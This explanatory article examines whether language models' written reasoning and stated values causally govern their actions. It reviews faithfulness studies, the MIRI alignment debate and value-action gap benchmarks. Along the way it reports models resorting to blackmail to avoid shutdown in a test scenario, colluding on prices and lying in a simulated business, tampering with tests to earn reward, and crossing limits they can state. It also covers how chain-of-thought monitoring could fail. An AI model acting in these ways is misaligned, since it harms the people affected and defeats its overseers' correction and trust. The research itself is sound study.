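# Whether a language model's stated reasoning and values govern its planning

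## What it would mean for stated reasoning and values to govern planning

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, will usually say when asked that reading a stranger's email is unacceptable, and give sensible reasons. Companies also run these models as agents, connected to files, programs and websites that they can act on, and such an agent may well have access to somebody's email. Researchers study whether the reasons a model writes down cause what it does next, and whether the values in that text limit how it uses its abilities. This matters to anyone who supervises these systems, because the text is much easier to read than the computation behind it.

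### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network converts all the tokens so far into numbers, and each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, determine how each layer does this. The final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, the surrounding software picks a token, and the network runs again with that token added.

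Most leading models are transformers, which are built around attention, a mechanism that lets the calculation at one position draw directly on activations at earlier positions. When a model writes the five-hundredth word of a reply, it can use the third word of the user's request without going through anything in between. A model can therefore write a page of reasoning before its answer even if that reasoning contributes nothing to the answer.

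The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers train a model. In pre-training, the network learns to predict how texts from an enormous collection continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the pre-trained network to an author who has to understand the characters in a story. In the paper's example, Linda needs David's recommendation for a job that he secretly wants, and a model must represent what David wants to continue the story well. A network at this stage can write moral argument for any character, including characters who don't act on it.

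Post-training then adjusts the weights so that the model replies to users as the developer wants. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards replies that people prefer. Another rewards results that a program can check, such as a correct sum or working code. How a model talks about values and how well it does technical tasks can therefore depend in large part on different rewards, although both rewards change the same weights.

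Marks and colleagues hold that post-training mainly refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. They leave open whether all of the system's goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant. If some of it comes from elsewhere in the network, a user who asks the Assistant about its values is questioning only part of the system.

### Chains of thought and agents

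A chain of thought is text that a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about a dark thing that sits dry until it drowns. A model that answered immediately said it was a sugar cube. A reasoning model, which developers train to write out steps first, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose coffee beans.

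A model's written reasoning can affect its later computation. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes how each reasoning token becomes part of the input to later runs of the network, though those runs may ignore it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reviews evidence that some attention units retrieve interim results from tokens the model has already written. It also covers models that solved complex reasoning tasks while writing only dots. Extra tokens give a network extra rounds of calculation whatever they spell, so a gain in accuracy from chains of thought does not show that their content produced it. Training does not ensure that the written reasoning is accurate either. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, a chain of thought is usually judged by its final answer, and a model can meet that standard without describing its own processing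 accurately.

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The developer writes software around the model, called scaffolding, that lists the available commands. When the model writes a command in the right format, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses a test scenario in which a model plays an office assistant and sends email by writing a block of text with an address, a subject and a body. The network produces the tokens for this action in the same way as the reasoning before it. Unless the developer adds a check, nothing in the loop compares the action with the reasoning.

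### Four claims that are easy to confuse

When people describe a model as acting on its reasons or its values, they may mean any of these:

- Stated values predict actions.
- Written reasoning causes actions.
- Written reasoning mentions everything that mattered.
- A value named in the reasoning limits what the model does.

Researchers, too, often confuse a model's written reasoning with its internal computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used the OpenAI model GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. By this count, 21.7% of the papers rested a central claim on the assumption that the text reflects the model's internal computation. Researchers call the degree to which the text reflects that computation its faithfulness.

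The weakest of the four claims is that what a model says predicts what it does. A model's stated values are what it says it values or judges right, and its revealed values are the priorities an observer can infer from the actions it chooses. A difference between the two is called a value-action gap. Even a perfect match would not mean that the statements cause the actions. For example, post-training might separately teach a model to condemn deceit and to avoid it. The model's answers to a questionnaire would then predict its conduct, even though nothing it said had influenced its actions.

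Stated reasoning can also help cause an action without mentioning everything that caused it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, studied models that answer multiple-choice questions after reading that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. The models often switch to that option without mentioning the professor in their reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such reasoning, which many researchers count as unfaithful, may only be incomplete, because the hint can influence the answer through the considerations that the reasoning does mention. Macar and colleagues found support for this when they copied similar reasoning, sentence by sentence, into a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the reasoning.

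Conversely, a model can state a motive that made little difference to its decision. In the email scenario, the model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and some models respond with blackmail. Their reasoning may include sentences about how important their own survival is. Macar and colleagues made four models rewrite their reasoning from many different points, 100 times for each sentence, and compared the outcomes. Removing the survival sentences hardly changed how often blackmail followed, while sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. The researchers call this a null finding and do not treat it as proof that self-preservation played no part inside the network. It is still good evidence that writing the survival sentences did little to cause the blackmail.

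The claim that stated values limit what a model does is the most demanding. A sentence such as "this would be dishonest" might change a model's behavior only by leading it to choose a different lie. A value acts as a limit only if its presence makes the actions it rules out less likely, even when one of them is the easiest way to finish the task. Observing a model that has no reason to take those actions doesn't test this.

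### "Govern" as counterfactual dependence

A statement governs an action, in the sense used here, if changing the statement while holding everything else fixed changes the action. Models choose tokens partly at random, so the comparison is between rates over many runs. Write P for the prompt (the instructions and everything else the model has received), C for the chain of thought and A for the action. Let C* be the same chain with only the statement changed. The effect of the statement is then

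Pr(A | P, C) − Pr(A | P, C*).

Suppose a company asks an agent to find a fault on one server and forbids it to touch any other machine. The agent comes across a second machine and writes in its reasoning, "this is out of scope", but in 80% of runs it logs in anyway. A researcher changes only that sentence, to "this is in scope", and reruns the agent from that point a few hundred times. If the agent still logs in 80% of the time, the sentence has no effect on this step. If the agent had instead logged in 10% of the time with "out of scope" and 80% with "in scope", the sentence would govern the step in the direction its meaning requires. With rates of 60% and 80%, the sentence would have some influence, but the agent would still break the rule more often than not.

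Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, draw the situation as two routes from prompt to answer, and the same picture serves for actions:

```
P (prompt) ───► C (chain of thought) ───► A (action)
    │                                         ▲
    └─────────────────────────────────────────┘
```

On the upper route, the prompt shapes the reasoning and the reasoning shapes the action. The lower route bypasses the reasoning, which is possible because attention lets the tokens of the action draw on the prompt directly. Good conduct therefore does not prove that the written reasons produced it. In the invented example, if the agent logged in 10% of the time under both wordings, the sentence would have no effect, yet the agent would mostly be following its instructions, perhaps by the lower route.

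Zaman and Srivastava measure the two routes by swapping one ingredient at a time. Let p(P, C) be the probability of an answer given a prompt and a chain of thought, P′ the prompt with a hint added, and C′ the chain that the model writes after reading P′. Averaged over many questions,

direct effect = p(P′, C) − p(P, C)

indirect effect = p(P, C′) − p(P, C).

The direct effect measures the hint's influence when the reasoning stays the same, and the indirect effect measures the influence of the changed reasoning without the hint. Both can occur in the same model, and in the tests with the professor's hint they were often of similar size.

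Jia and colleagues use the diagram to define three properties of a chain of thought. It is sufficient if C alone predicts A with little uncertainty, meaning that the entropy H(A | C) is low. It is complete if P adds almost nothing to that prediction, meaning that the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero. It is necessary if A depends causally on C. These properties are logically independent. For example, a chain can match the answer perfectly even when the model works the answer out from the prompt alone. Researchers can establish necessity only by changing C and observing A, so reading transcripts is not enough. Saying that a particular statement governs an action means that the statement is necessary in this causal sense.

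### The test in practice

Researchers have run versions of this test on real systems. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), they combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the reasoning's original action a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, and the prompt's original action 0.13 to 0.17. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), researchers swapped the name of an object in the text that guides a robot. A corrected chain of thought recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to an error in the instruction. Putting the same error in the chain of thought lowered the success rate by 20.8 points, even though the instruction was correct.

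How much a model's stated reasoning affects its output varies with the task. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that replacing only a navigation model's chain of thought lowered its score on navigation decisions from 72.14% to 11.84%. On a second task, plotting a path, the average error grew only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres, partly because the edits reached less of the relevant text. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) reports that a model answered some school mathematics problems correctly even though interventions on its reasoning had no more effect than the controls.

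These results show that written reasoning sometimes affects what a model does. They are weaker evidence about values, because the robot and navigation edits changed facts, such as which object to pick up, and a transplanted chain carries over a whole line of thought. They don't establish whether a single sentence about what is permitted has a comparable effect.

Holding everything else fixed is also difficult. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences inserted to discourage blackmail had small and unstable effects, because the model often ignored or soon overwrote text that it would not have produced itself. Sentences with the same meaning taken from the model's own possible continuations had much larger effects. A model may also restate an idea a few lines after a researcher has deleted it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that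 a model's answer typically settles suddenly, well before the reasoning ends. The steps after this commitment point leave the probability of the answer unchanged, so editing them will show no effect even if an earlier sentence was decisive. In the invented example, an unchanged rate of 80% would be evidence against the sentence's influence only after the researcher had accounted for these possibilities.

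### What each kind of evidence can establish

- Questionnaires can establish what values a model states and, when researchers also record its choices, whether the statements predict them.
- Interventions can establish whether a particular change to the text or the activations changes the action in the setting tested.
- Probes, small classifiers that researchers train on activations, can establish that the network holds a piece of information at a given moment.
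- Evaluations can establish what a model does in a constructed task, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use.
- Incident replays, in which investigators restart an agent many times from one point in a recorded run, can establish how often it repeats an action and whether a change at that point makes a difference.

Probes and interventions are most useful together. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that predicted from a model's activations whether it would use a tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. The probe alone did not show that the model's behaviour depended on this information. When they altered the activations along the direction that encodes the decision, the behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. A similar technique failed to switch the type of behaviour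 studied in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

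## Arguments that moral text and planning are separate, and that they are joined

Before researchers could change a model's decision by altering its activations, they were already arguing about whether an AI system that knows what people value will act on that knowledge. Their arguments don't settle how any particular model works, but they lead to different expectations about experimental results.

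### The case for separation

The case that moral text and planning are separate rests on three premises:

1. A model learns to write moral text by predicting human writing.
2. It becomes better at planning because developers reward results.
3. Nothing in either process makes the planning depend on the moral text.

The first premise describes pre-training well, because a network that can continue both an honest person's words and a swindler's has not yet been trained to act on either. It describes post-training less well, because developers also reward replies in which the model refuses to deceive someone.

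Rewarding results works differently. Suppose a developer rewards an agent whenever its code passes a set of tests. An agent that tampers with the tests unnoticed earns the same reward as one that repairs the code. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, every token in a successful run becomes more likely, whether or not it helped. The agent could therefore develop a habit of writing about the importance of honest work without that text affecting what it does.

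The third premise is the weakest. Even if nothing forces a connection between words and plans, training may produce one, so the argument shows only that a gap is possible. People who expect a gap need another reason, and many of the proposed ones came up in an online debate in 2023.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

The debate concerned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about a genie that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and throws her out. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which floods a room because it was told to fill a cauldron.

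Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should make MIRI's researchers more hopeful. He distinguished three things: an AI that understands human values, an explicit function that people can query to learn how good an outcome is, and an AI that cares about producing good outcomes. An AI that merely understood values might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 answered ethical questions almost as well as an average person, in text anyone could read, so Barnett thought it came close to providing the function. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes, but he noted that it generally did what its users meant, and in a later restatement he relied mainly on this behavior.

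Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgments accurately. He said the hard part was getting human values into the system's preferences, and that the complexity of those values made this harder. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which might belong in the finished device but would not remove the main obstacle. Soares cited the abstract of his earlier paper, where he had written that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

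Yudkowsky's distinction between prediction and preference is hard to apply to current models. One participant in the thread asked what anyone knew about the inside of GPT-4 that would justify saying it only predicted human preferences. Another observed that predicting preferences and fulfilling them are nearly the same thing in such a system. For example, if an agent's software runs whatever command the network predicts a helpful assistant would write, predicting a command is enough to carry it out.

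Vojta Kovarik, who shared MIRI's reading of its own history, granted that current models do care about people's preferences. He thought the difficulty was making powerful systems care robustly, which meant having no competing aims, applying their values correctly in new situations, and keeping to them when pursuing a goal much more intensely. He said he would change his mind if developers could build models that users cannot trick out of their guardrails, without adding separate filters. Asking how robustly a model cares is more useful than asking whether it really cares, because researchers can test when a value stops affecting conduct but have no agreed test for real caring.

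Barnett also supported deliberately making moral text govern planning, by using one model (the judge) to rate whether outcomes are good and rewarding a second model, which is learning to act, based on those ratings. With several caveats, Barnett gave this general strategy a better than even chance of working. Daniel Kokotajlo asked which goal the second model would learn. It might aim for outcomes that the judge rates as good, outcomes that the judge would rate as good if it were working normally, or outcomes that are good. All three goals earn the same reward in ordinary training, but they would lead to different behavior if the second model could tamper with the judge or found a harmful text that the judge happened to score highly.

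### Whether training corrects values as it corrects beliefs

Rob Bensinger, the third MIRI researcher Barnett addressed, gave a reason to expect AI systems to become skilled without gaining good values. Reality, he wrote, "bites back" at false beliefs but not at bad preferences. A flaw in reasoning that causes mistakes in biochemistry will probably cause mistakes in economics too, so training on almost any subject helps correct it. Being less moral doesn't make a system worse at astrophysics. Many kinds of training can therefore make a system competent without giving it good preferences, which require training aimed at them.

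A commenter called 1a3orn answered that developers decide which errors training penalises. If half of a model's training examples reward right conduct, training penalises wrong preferences as much as false beliefs. Bensinger replied by imagining an AI whose makers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe, but which actually wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that making diamonds will help. It would make diamonds as diligently as an AI with the intended goal, so both would earn the same reward. 1a3orn was unconvinced and argued that feedback becomes more detailed as a system improves. For example, a system that has learnt never to lie will lose reward when it fails to lie to a Nazi.

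1a3orn's answer refutes the simple version of the third premise, since developers reward conduct as well as results. How much it helps depends on how often an agent meets situations like those in which training rewarded or penalized its conduct, which will differ between developers and between tasks. For example, an agent trained on polite refusals in conversation may have had little practice at stopping halfway through a long technical job.

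Another contributor put the dispute in terms of simplicity. Let W be the network's internal model of the world, and let K(G | W) be the length of the shortest description of a goal G for a network that already contains W. A network that represents honesty well needs few extra bits to make honesty its goal. But a better W also makes it easier to specify other goals, such as pleasing whoever grades the work. If training favours the simplest goal that earns the reward, the quantity that matters is

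K(intended goal | W) − K(rival goal | W),

and better understanding does not necessarily reduce it. The formula states the disagreement without measuring anything.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives a reason to think that the intended goal has an advantage, while accepting that a model can know what honesty means without being motivated by it. Current models have to grasp concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early in their development, which makes those concepts more likely to structure their motives. This is a reason to expect a connection in general, but it does not show how strong the connection is when honesty gets in the way of finishing a task.

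### Whether capabilities generalise further than values

Nate Soares (2022) had already made a stronger prediction in *A central AI alignment problem*. He argued that AI systems will at some point begin to work well in domains far beyond their training, and will be able to reshape the world in ways that humans can but chimpanzees cannot. He called this a "sharp left turn", and predicted that alignment, meaning roughly that a system pursues what its developers intended, would fail to generalise along with the capabilities.

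Writing a sound paragraph about what an operator would permit is a capability. If Soares is right, it should carry over to new domains along with planning, but without the disposition to act on the paragraph. An agent in an unfamiliar domain might then describe its limits correctly and still exceed them.

MIRI's researchers often support such predictions by comparing training with evolution. A 2017 research agenda that Barnett quotes notes that people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable do not suddenly object to contraceptives. They understand what natural selection "intended" but are unmoved by it. The comparison is weakened by the fact that developers can train a model on concepts it already has. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that natural selection could not aim human motives directly at genetic fitness, a concept our ancestors didn't have.

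The argument also depends heavily on the word "predictably". Soares says that the passage summarises his point and does not argue for it. Other writers hold the reverse, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of both positions with a mostly pessimistic conclusion, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how independently AI systems will work and how closely people will supervise them. The distinction is useful for present agents too. A person who checks an agent's work every few minutes can quickly correct it in new situations, but an agent that works alone for days has only the values it started with.

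### One network and one character

The first reason to think moral text and planning are joined is that the same network writes both the moral paragraph and the command. Marks and colleagues describe internal features for traits such as secrecy and sycophancy, which are strongly active when the network reads about people with those traits. When researchers inject these features into the activations, the Assistant shows the same traits. Training a model to act differently can also change what it says. Models trained to write insecure code have gone on to express a wish to harm people, an effect called emergent misalignment.

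A model's moral text and its planning can be connected because they share a network, but sharing a network doesn't guarantee a connection. For example, Marks and colleagues compare training a model never to produce sexual content to adding a filter through which everything must pass. Such a filter can control what the model writes without changing the values of any character it portrays.

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model links moral text and planning more closely, because it treats the Assistant as one character that both speaks and acts. They give two main reasons to expect this. Post-training may teach a network little that is fundamentally new, in which case most of its behaviour comes from characters it learned to portray in pre-training. And since nearly all post-training consists of dialogues that a helpful, knowledgeable person could have written, adapting an existing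 character is a simple way to fit them. They compare this to evolution adapting the same forelimb bones to different uses in different vertebrates. If they are right, the same character answers questionnaires and carries out tasks, so its answers should be some evidence of how it will act.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about an imaginary coin toss, in which heads would mean an easy probability problem and tails would mean helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the network wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the pre-trained network typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. Post-training had therefore given the network a preference that affected more than the Assistant's own replies. This could support the view that moral text and planning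 are joined, but it leaves open what was acting on the preference, since the Assistant was not speaking.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities for what lies behind the Assistant. At the extremes, the network could be an alien agent for which the Assistant is only a mask, or a neutral simulator with no aims of its own. Between these is a network that has learned to switch between characters. If developers rewarded it for keeping users engaged, it might select whichever character did this best, even though none of them wanted engagement. One character might then answer a question about values and a different one act later.

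Heavier post-training could make such mechanisms more likely. The evidence on how much post-training teaches is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training data. In another study they cite, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They say that their view did not seem to predict behaviour any less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression rather than a measurement, from people who find the view useful.

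Marks and colleagues are unsure whether a network treats the chain of thought as the Assistant's thinking or as calculation that helps to portray the Assistant. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It wrote in its reasoning that this was correct, but began its reply with "No", then apologised and corrected itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple arithmetic questions, which made the network portray a confused character. Whichever description is right, the bias overrode the conclusion the model had just written in its reasoning.

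Even if a model plays a single character, that character can be a hypocrite. When told to maximise profits in a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Characters who disapprove of lying in general but lie for a client are familiar from human writing, so the persona view links stated values to conduct only if the character lives by what it says.

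*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a way to test whether a network merely predicts what its character would say or itself has the character's concern for people, which ordinary conversation doesn't reveal. The researchers tell Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, that its character has false beliefs, for instance that chlorine gas is harmless. A network that merely predicts the character should call the gas harmless, while one that has the character's concern should still warn people about it.

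### Whether long plans have to pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, gives another argument for connection, one that assumes nothing about characters. Each layer of a transformer works from the layers below it, so a result from the top layer can get back to the lower layers only as a written token. A network with L layers can therefore carry out about L steps in sequence before it has to write a token, and about L × T steps if it writes T tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. For a sufficiently hard task, the model has to use the text as working memory.

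Yudkowsky, who is on the other side of the debate, wrote in 2023 that the rise of language models was a small reason for hope, because developers might manage to make readable sentences an essential part of a system's core thinking. He considered the opacity of neural networks in general a much larger reason for pessimism.

The argument is weakest when a harmful choice doesn't require a long plan. An agent deciding whether to log in to a server it has been told to leave alone may need far fewer steps than its layers provide. Text can also serve as working memory without being readable, as it did for the models that solved problems while writing only dots. Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor chains of thought fragile. They warn that more reinforcement learning could make the chains harder to read, and that new designs that reason in activations instead of tokens would remove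 the need for text.

A defender can reply that supervisors worry most about long, covert schemes, which need the most working memory. This is a good reason to read chains of thought, but it doesn't show that stated values govern actions, because a model can write out its entire plan in text whose moral sentences have no effect on the plan. Similarly, a burglar might rely on notes that include a remark that stealing is wrong.

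### The comparison with people

People also give inaccurate explanations of their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right by a wide margin, but none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with plausible theories about what causes such behaviour, rather than by observing their own thinking.

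People can misjudge their own reasons, so it is unsurprising that a model trained on human explanations produces fluent but inaccurate ones. But a model whose stated reasoning is inaccurate may still behave well, just as someone who misjudges why they chose a pair of stockings may still keep promises.

But the shoppers explained their choices after making them, so their explanations couldn't affect those choices. A model writes its chain of thought before it acts, so even a reason that began as a rationalisation can change the action, unless the model has already passed its commitment point. The model also learned to explain itself partly by imitating people like those shoppers, so similar explanations don't imply similar causes. Researchers can come close to returning a model to the moment before its choice with one thought altered, which psychologists cannot do with a shopper.

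### What each position predicts

The arguments lead to different predictions for the main kinds of evidence. The last column applies to tasks hard enough to need written working memory.

| Evidence | Moral text and planning are separate | One character speaks and acts | Long plans need text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Answers predict actions only where training happened to reward both | Answers predict actions in many settings, including new ones | No clear prediction |
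| Edited reasoning | Changing a moral sentence changes later talk more than it changes the action | Edits that imply a different character change the action | Changing a step of the plan changes the result, whatever happens to the moral sentences |
| Internal plans | The network can settle on an action without using its representations of right and wrong | Choices and moral statements draw on the same internal features | Short plans can form inside the network, but long ones need written steps |
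| Agent conduct | Agents break limits they can state, especially in unfamiliar tasks with strong rewards for success | Agents stay in character, including any faults the character has | Long, complicated misconduct leaves signs in the written reasoning |

A model could give good answers to a questionnaire under any of these views, so such answers do little to decide between them. When an agent correctly states a limit and then crosses it, a supporter of the persona view can always say that the model was playing a hypocrite, even though the behavior looks like clear evidence that moral text and planning are separate. The hypocrisy explanation is testable only if researchers describe the character in advance, using evidence other than the action they want to explain.

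## Tests that compare the values models state with the actions they choose

Because a model's answers to a questionnaire say little on their own, researchers compare them with choices that the same model makes. Most studies follow roughly this design:

1. Researchers ask the model which values matter most and rank the values by its answers.
2. They describe situations in which the values favour different actions, and the model chooses an action.
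3. They count each choice as a win for the values that support the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the alternative, which gives a second ranking.
4. They measure how closely the two rankings agree.

The model usually answers the questionnaire and the dilemmas in separate conversations, so its questionnaire answers are not in its context when it chooses an action. The design therefore tests only whether stated values predict choices.

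### A worked example

Suppose a model ranks five values, and its choices in a set of dilemmas produce a different order.

| Value | Stated rank | Rank from choices | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Privacy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kindness | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fairness | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Creativity | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For n values without ties,

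ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (5 × 24) = 0.6.

This invented model mostly chooses in line with its stated priorities, although honesty drops from first place to third when it competes with other values. A correlation of 0.6 is weak evidence with only five values, because 21 of the 120 possible orders would score at least that high.

A low correlation between the values a model states and the actions it chooses doesn't necessarily mean that the model is inconsistent. Someone can sincerely rank honesty above kindness and still tell a white lie, because very little honesty is at stake. A dilemma includes details about how much of each value is at stake, which are missing from an abstract question about values.

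### What the main comparisons found

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, applied this design to situations that matter for AI safety. They drew 16 values from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the dilemmas in AIRiskDilemmas, their test set of 3,000. In one dilemma, a model discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but shutting that AI down would halt trials helping terminally ill patients. Their ranking method, LitmusValues, gives each value an Elo rating, the kind of score used for chess players, based on its wins and losses.

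The correlation between stated and revealed rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two random rankings of 16 values would have a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.318 nearly a quarter of the time, so these results suggest no clear relationship rather than that the models tend to do the opposite of what they say.

Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but it came first in their choices. They protected privacy more than their answers suggested, so a value-action gap is not always hypocrisy. The scoring may explain part of privacy's high rank. When several values support the same action, each receives the win, so privacy could rise because it often appears alongside other values the models favour.

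Chiu and colleagues also found that the models' choices were more consistent than their statements. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.762 for its choices across five contexts and 0.550 for its answers across five wordings of the question. Answers that change with the wording can't correlate strongly with anything else, so some of the measured gap between statements and choices may come from the questionnaire. The values inferred from choices helped to predict harmful behaviour on HarmBench, a separate safety test.

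Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, covered more values and settings. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics to make 132 scenarios, such as health in Nigeria. They took 56 values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. For every value in every scenario, they generated one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. Each model rated its agreement with the value and separately chose between the two actions.

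Shen and colleagues report substantial gaps. Their main score, called F1, has a maximum of 1 and ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. Several models also scored lower in African and Asian settings than in North American and European ones. Yet the models' statements and choices conflicted in only 14% to 19% of the 7,392 comparisons. The two results are compatible because of how F1 works here:

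F1 = 2R / (2R + M),

where R is the number of cases in which the model rejected a value both in words and in its choice, and M is the number of mismatches. Cases in which it accepted the value both times don't count at all, although models accepted values in roughly 70% to 80% of their responses. A model can therefore match its statements most of the time and still get a low score. GPT-3.5-turbo's score was less than a third of GPT-4o-mini's, but its mismatch rate was 19.2% against 15.5%.

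The direction of the mismatches also differed between the models. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value in words but chose an action that supported it. Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse in 903 of its 1,106 mismatches.

Some of these mismatches are debatable. In one, a model said it disagreed with "social power" in Indian workplaces, then chose an action in which a person makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. Shen and colleagues treat this as a warning that a model might act without human oversight, but an ordinary manager could also do these things.

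*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, which helps to show how large a gap between stated values and choices is normal. The study turned 3,000 Reddit posts, mostly requests for advice, into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each offering four actions that express different values. Ten models answered these questions and a standard questionnaire about values. So did 47 people, though each saw only a sample of the scenarios. The Pearson correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Because each profile covers only ten values, this difference is too small to show that models are less consistent than people.

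The models' choices also correlated with one another at 0.99 to 1.00, while the correlations between pairs of people ranged widely, and some were strongly negative. The ten models therefore provide much less independent evidence than ten people would.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether models could tell which actions expressed which values. When given a value and asked to pick the action that best matched it, four models were correct 88.7% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. The gap is therefore unlikely to come mainly from models failing to recognise the values in the options.

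### Whether reasoning first closes the gap

Models write advice more often than they choose from a list, and they can reason before writing it. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether such advice matches the values models state. Their framework, VALDI, has 4,941 scenarios in which someone needs guidance. For each scenario, the model first stated whether advice to that person should encourage, discourage or be neutral toward each of ten values, so the test did not compare an abstract ranking with advice for a specific situation. The model then wrote one reply directly and another after four steps of written reasoning. A separate language model judged which values each reply encouraged or discouraged.

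The table shows how well the replies matched the stated values in a sample of 500 scenarios, measured by an F1 score averaged over the three labels.

| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

All four models did better than random labels, so their statements about values carried some information about the advice they gave. Reasoning lowered the match between statements and advice in three models and raised it slightly in Gemini-3-Flash. Chiu and colleagues had similarly found that letting three reasoning models think longer had little effect on the values their choices revealed.

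The scores probably overstate how often the advice contradicted the stated values. VALDI treats a value that a reply doesn't mention as neutral. It therefore counts a mismatch when a model states that it aims to encourage security and then writes a short reply about something else, even if the advice is safe. The judge also makes mistakes, although its labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators.

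Rakshit and colleagues then tried to repair the mismatches. Rewriting the final reply worked better than correcting the reasoning and letting the model write a new reply. This could mean that the replies depend only loosely on the reasoning, but rewriting the reply directly changes the text that the judge scores, so it would have an advantage even if the reasoning mattered a great deal.

### What changes when models may answer "equal" or "depends"

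The main objection to this research is that most tests force a choice between two options. A forced answer looks the same whether the model has a firm priority, leans slightly one way or has no preference. Suppose a test compares five values, which make ten pairs, and a model has firm views on four pairs but answers the other six more or less arbitrarily. Most of the comparisons behind its stated ranking are then noise, so the ranking could correlate poorly with the model's choices even if the model's firm views predicted them perfectly.

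In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models the LitmusValues questions and the AIRiskDilemmas scenarios, and tested how much it matters whether the models can also answer that two options are equal or that it depends. They excluded these neutral answers when they calculated the rankings.

When models had to choose between options both in stating their values and in the dilemmas, the correlation between the two varied widely across models, and Llama-3.1-405B scored about 0.2. When models could answer neutrally about their values but still had to choose in the dilemmas, correlations rose markedly, to about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B, and more capable models tended to score higher. When models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models.

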